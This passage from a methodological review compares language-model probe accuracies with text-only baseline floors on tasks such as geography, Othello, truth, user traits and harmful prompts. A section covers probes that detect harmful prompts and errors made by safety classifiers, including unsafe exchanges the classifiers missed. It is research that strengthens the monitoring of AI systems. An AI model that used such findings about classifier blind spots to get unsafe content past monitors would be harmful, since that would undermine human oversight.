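| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46 and 58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75 and 86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21 and 54 |

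Spelling is surprisingly informative about location. Some names contain an explicit cue, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and spelling often indicates the language of a region. Even so, the probes recover 63 to 77 percent of the headroom for world and US places, so the hidden states contain geographical knowledge that the classifiers could not get from the names.

A probe could predict world coordinates well from a hidden state that encoded only the country, because much of the variation in coordinates is between countries. Good predictions alone are therefore not evidence of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this kind of problem by holding out whole regions.

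New York is a stricter test because all the places are in one city. The larger model's score is within the floor's 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the largest model did best and suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but a model that better preserves the boroughs and numbers in the place names would produce the same trend. Their probes also did only slightly better than chance on held-out boroughs.

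On dates, the smaller model's probes score 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but they recover 46 percent of the headroom above the text-only floor for historical figures and 75 percent for entertainment. The entertainment data keep all works by one creator on the same side of the split, so a classifier can't apply what it learned from some of a creator's titles to the rest, which probably explains the low floor. The floor's interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.28, but the share recovered by the smaller model's probes stays between 71 and 78 percent across it.

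### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. They reported that nonlinear probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, and linear probes with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.79. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes do better when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move.

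Garg trained new probes on 1,000 random games and compared them with three increasingly rich baselines, none of which computes which discs flip. Always guessing the most common answer is right 46 percent of the time.

| Method | Black or white | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus who played on the square and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
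| Linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The third baseline uses the board as it would look if players never flipped a disc. The linear black/white probe recovers one-third of the headroom above the first baseline but scores below the third baseline, so disc placement is enough to explain its score. The nonlinear probe recovers 72 percent of the headroom above the first baseline but 45 percent of the headroom above the third. The linear "mine/theirs" probe still recovers 92 percent of the headroom above the third.

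The linear black/white probe's accuracy of 0.74 is below the floor of 0.80, partly because the floor comes from a nonlinear classifier. A linear classifier with the same information reaches 0.76. Conditional probing still shows no benefit from the hidden state for black and white, where adding it to the placement features changes accuracy by −0.001. For "mine" and "theirs", adding it raises accuracy by 0.18.

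A single model can produce both results if it tracks the board relative to the current player. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 stands for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it may do badly at predicting the colour even if the hidden state contains both values perfectly. A nonlinear probe can learn the product. The low linear score was therefore weak evidence for a representation of the board, but it is no evidence against one.

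The overall accuracies also understate the "mine/theirs" result. Apart from the four central squares, which start with discs, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The third baseline can therefore identify almost all empty squares easily, but it is right on only 65 percent of occupied squares. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied, so the linear probe would be right on about 97 percent of them even if all its errors fell there. A baseline that approximated the flips would narrow this gap, but a linear probe is unlikely to be computing the flips itself.

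### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a single direction in a model's hidden states separates true statements from false ones, and that a direction found with one set of statements also works on others. Garg's text classifiers used short word and character sequences from the statements. They scored close to the chance level of 0.50 on most of the data sets, such as statements about which country a city is in.

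The text classifiers, however, scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of number comparisons. A linear classifier can judge a statement such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" by giving each number word a positive weight that grows with the number and giving pairs such as "than fifty" a negative weight. The sum of the weights then indicates whether the statement is true. A probe trained and tested on these sets can therefore score only slightly higher than the text classifiers.

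The results for transfer between data sets are more varied:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
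| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first two rows, the wording that helps on the training set is useless on the test set, yet the probes are nearly perfect. This is good evidence that the probes detect something the sets share besides vocabulary. That could be truth or something correlated with it. For instance, true statements may be more probable as text than false ones, and an n-gram classifier trained on number comparisons would not pick up that difference.

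In the third row, a rule that works for "larger than" gives the wrong answer to every "smaller than" statement, and the 13B model's probe fails in almost the same way. The type of probe suggests why training on both sets helps. Its direction is the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. If the hidden states encode both truth and the order of the numbers, that difference is roughly

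truth + order, for "larger than"

truth − order, for "smaller than"

and with equal amounts of both, the order cancels out. Researchers can use the same trick deliberately, by combining training sets in which a known shortcut points in opposite directions.

### Characteristics of users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation, and used them as evidence that the model represents its user internally. Their "reading" probes use the hidden state after an added prompt that asks about the user. Their "control" probes, which they also used to steer the model, use the hidden state at the end of the user's message.

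| Characteristic | Text floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the reading probes score within the floor's interval, and all the control probes score below the floor. With so little headroom, the recovered share is too unstable to be useful.

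The floor is high because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while role-playing users with a given characteristic, and they made that characteristic obvious. A classifier that sees only the user's side does as well as one that sees the whole conversation. Classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations score only 0.76 to 0.90 on Llama-2-Chat's, so some of the cues are specific to the model that wrote the conversations rather than to the characteristic.

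Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out a model of the user. Part of the existing data may allow a better test. A text-only classifier predicts gender with an accuracy of 0.95 on GPT-3.5's conversations but only 0.77 on Llama-2-Chat's, so a probe trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations could outperform it by up to 23 percentage points.

### How a floor can weaken one claim and strengthen another

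The floor depends on the labels, the texts and the split, but not on the language model. The same model and probing method can therefore give convincing evidence on one data set and none on another. A truth probe that scores 0.97 on translations, where the floor is 0.49, covers 94 percent of the range between the floor and a perfect score. The same score on the "smaller than" statements would equal the floor.

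A low floor strengthens a claim because it removes a rival explanation. Before Garg's analysis, a sceptic could attribute the probes' success on translations to wording. A text classifier scoring at chance answers that objection, whereas raising the probe's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.99 would not have. Accounting for the floor can also change rankings. The smaller Llama-2 model's probes score higher on world places than on entertainment (0.88 against 0.79) but recover less of the headroom above the floor (70 against 75 percent).

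Since a better text classifier could raise any of these floors, the safest verdicts are those where the existing floor already matches the probe.

### Harmful prompts and the mistakes of safety classifiers

Probes for harmful prompts have the same problem as those for user characteristics. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the final layer of several language models to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same data sets. They then gave the same splits to naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or runs of two or three words:

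score = log [P(malicious) / P(benign)] + Σ_g count(g) × log [P(g | malicious) / P(g | benign)]

Here g is a word or run of words, and a positive score means "malicious". The classifier treats every occurrence as independent evidence, so it can't capture how words combine beyond the length of a run. Its accuracy still ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, with most results above 0.95.

Wang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. That is fair for most of the data sets, but on the worst ones naive Bayes has an error rate of 16 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the probes. A tuned logistic regression might close some of this gap.

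The design of the data is a more basic problem. Each test combines one collection of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts, so a prompt's source determines its label. With each collection treated as a condition, the chance floor is 100 percent. A probe with perfect accuracy could therefore be detecting the style of a collection, even if naive Bayes had scored much lower.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used a different label and got a different result. They probed the hidden states of three existing safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label exchanges as safe or unsafe, to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with another language model's application of a written policy. When a probe's estimated probability of error was above 50%, the system reversed the verdict.

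The most important errors are unsafe exchanges that a classifier labelled safe. Across three classifiers and two data sets, probes on the hidden states caught 29.1 to 80.6 percent of these errors. Logistic regressions on word and character n-grams caught 6.6 to 55.8 percent, at least 21.6 points less than the hidden-state probes in every comparison. Probes given only the classifier's decision score caught 10.1 to 47.9 points less than the hidden-state probes.

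The two studies are compatible. An exchange that a safety classifier missed probably doesn't look unsafe on the surface, or the classifier would have flagged it. The label therefore excludes many of the cases where a word such as "bomb" gives away the answer, which lowers the text-only baseline's score and gives the hidden states more room to improve on it. Sandoval and Topcu note that they adapted the earlier study's n-gram features to a new target and did not repeat its experiment.

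The differences may be somewhat too large. Sandoval and Topcu tuned the penalty on large weights for the hidden-state probes but used a fixed setting for the text classifiers, with a weaker penalty than any they tried for the probes. The share of errors caught also depends on the cut-off. A text classifier could rank the missed exchanges well yet catch few of them because it is rarely confident enough to reverse a verdict. Comparing AUROCs, or the shares caught at an equal rate of false alarms, would show whether this happened. Tuning alone seems unlikely to remove a gap of more than 20 points in all six combinations.

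### Prompts with misleading wording

Another way to lower the text floor is to write test items whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that predict three yes-or-no labels for a request to an assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. One test question states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The report's title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the question.

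They trained the probes and three text baselines on the same 1,600 ordinary requests and tested them on 220 misleading ones, each aimed at one of the labels. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Label targeted | Single words and word pairs (%) | With character n-grams (%) | Sentence embeddings (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information (77 requests) | 61.0 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
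| Processing (70) | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Change (73) | 79.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 97.3 |
| All (220) | 61.8 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 79.1 |

The probe's overall lead is 17 points, or 37 requests. The sentence embeddings come from a separate neural network, so the probe beats more than simple word counts. The leads for individual labels are less certain. For the outside information label, the probe gets only six more requests right than the best baseline.

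The probes also depend on wording to some extent. The probe got all three labels right on 94.0 percent of ordinary test requests and 60.5 percent of the misleading ones. The text baseline that scored best on ordinary requests fell further, from 86.0 to 35.9 percent.

The selection of the test items may favour the probe. One language model wrote the items, and Choo and colleagues kept only those whose labels another model could correctly work out from the text. Requests that language models tend to mislabel are therefore probably under-represented. The items are also designed to make surface cues fail, so the 17-point lead shows that the probe uses information besides these cues, but it doesn't measure how much the probe relies on them for ordinary requests. On ordinary requests, the probe leads the best baseline by 8 points for all three labels together.

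### Beating the strongest of several baselines

A rule for these comparisons must specify the baseline and the margin by which a probe must beat it. One option is to train several baselines separately and compare the probe with the best. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) provides a clear example. Its probes assigned 1,128 educational questions to six levels of difficulty, from recall to creative work, with about 90 percent accuracy. A TF-IDF classifier reached 73 percent and sentence embeddings reached 62 percent. TF-IDF was the stronger baseline despite being simpler, so reporting only the embeddings would have overstated the probes' lead by 11 points. The probes' 17-point lead over TF-IDF is far larger than the sampling error, which is about one point for each score.

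*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a smaller gap between probes and baselines. Its probes read the hidden state just before the answer and predict whether a model will refuse a question or give a wrong answer. The four baselines use TF-IDF, numerical text features, those features plus the question's subject, and those features plus both its subject and expected difficulty. The probes beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B.

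The first margin is about four times the standard deviation across the five test folds (1.9 points), while the last is within the variation between folds. Llama may still have the signal. It refused 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so the date in a question almost determines the label, and a probe has little room to improve on the text-only classifier. On two other sets of questions, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the text-only classifier by 18 to 25 points.

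Small margins are also biased in the probe's favour, because the study picks the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. Suppose no method has a real advantage and each score varies independently with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 29 scores is then about 2.0 points above the average and the best of four about 1.0, so selection alone gives the probe a one-point lead. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real bias is smaller for the same amount of noise. The study's test with shuffled labels suggests that margins of around one point are not evidence of a real advantage. Choosing the layer and the baseline on separate validation data removes the bias.

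The remaining uncertainty depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. Let b be the number of items that only the probe gets right, c the number that only the baseline gets right, and n the total. The margin is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For Qwen, n is 549, so a margin of 7.4 points is about 41 questions. If b is 61 and c is 20, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 11. With a similar number of disagreements, a margin of 2.2 points would have an interval from −1 to 5. In a test of this size, a margin must therefore be a little over 3 points to be distinguishable from zero, or about 4 if the researchers have not removed the selection bias. The formula leaves out variation from retraining the classifiers, which would widen the intervals.

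### Beating a classifier of the difference between two sets

A different rule is needed when the label records which of two sets a text came from, such as a malicious and a benign prompt collection, because any difference between the sets can help the probe. Braun compares benchmark questions a model may have been trained on with questions it was not trained on, and puts all the surface features into one classifier. These features include average input embeddings, character n-grams, length, punctuation, and the probability that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

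Combining everything sounds stricter than picking the best of several baselines, but it can backfire. In simulations without any contamination, Braun tested whether the best layer's lead over the surface classifier was significant at the 5 percent level:

| Number of surface features | Balanced accuracy of the surface classifier | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53 |
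| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99 |

Enlarging the n-gram vocabulary without adding items gives the surface classifier more weights to estimate from the same data, which can lower its accuracy. The probe then appears to have an advantage, although its hidden states and the difference between the sets haven't changed. Researchers should check on validation data that adding features improves the baseline, and keep the smaller version if it doesn't.

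Braun's solution is to stop testing the size of the lead and test how accuracy changes across layers. If the layers have weights w_ℓ that add up to zero, a is the probe's accuracy and B is the surface classifier's, then

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (a_ℓ − B) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ a_ℓ

so B drops out. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to decode with depth, and in one simulation this raised the false alarms to 72 percent. Braun therefore splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well probes separate these at each layer, and subtracts the result. The two comparisons must use equally many items, because probe accuracy depends on the amount of data. With half as many items for the correction, false alarms rose from 6.7 to 21.7 percent in one of the simulations.

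The correction itself varies 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results, so the test has to include its error. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(1 + 1.30²) = 1.64 to √(1 + 1.56²) = 1.85

times that of the shuffled results alone. The result must therefore be 64 to 85 percent larger than the permutation test suggests to reach the same level of significance. A fixed margin in points would not work for this rule, since the uncertainty depends on how well the researcher's split imitates the real difference between the sets.

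No margin can compensate for sets that are too different. Braun requires that, without contamination, someone who sees only the text could do no better than chance at telling which set an item comes from. Malicious and benign prompts can't fully meet this condition, because the harm is usually visible in the text, but pairs with the same sentence structure and similar vocabulary would come closer. For code, the condition rules out taking all the vulnerable functions from one project and all the safe ones from another. Matched variables from the same kinds of programs avoid most of that difference, so the strongest of several well-tuned text baselines is a reasonable standard for them.
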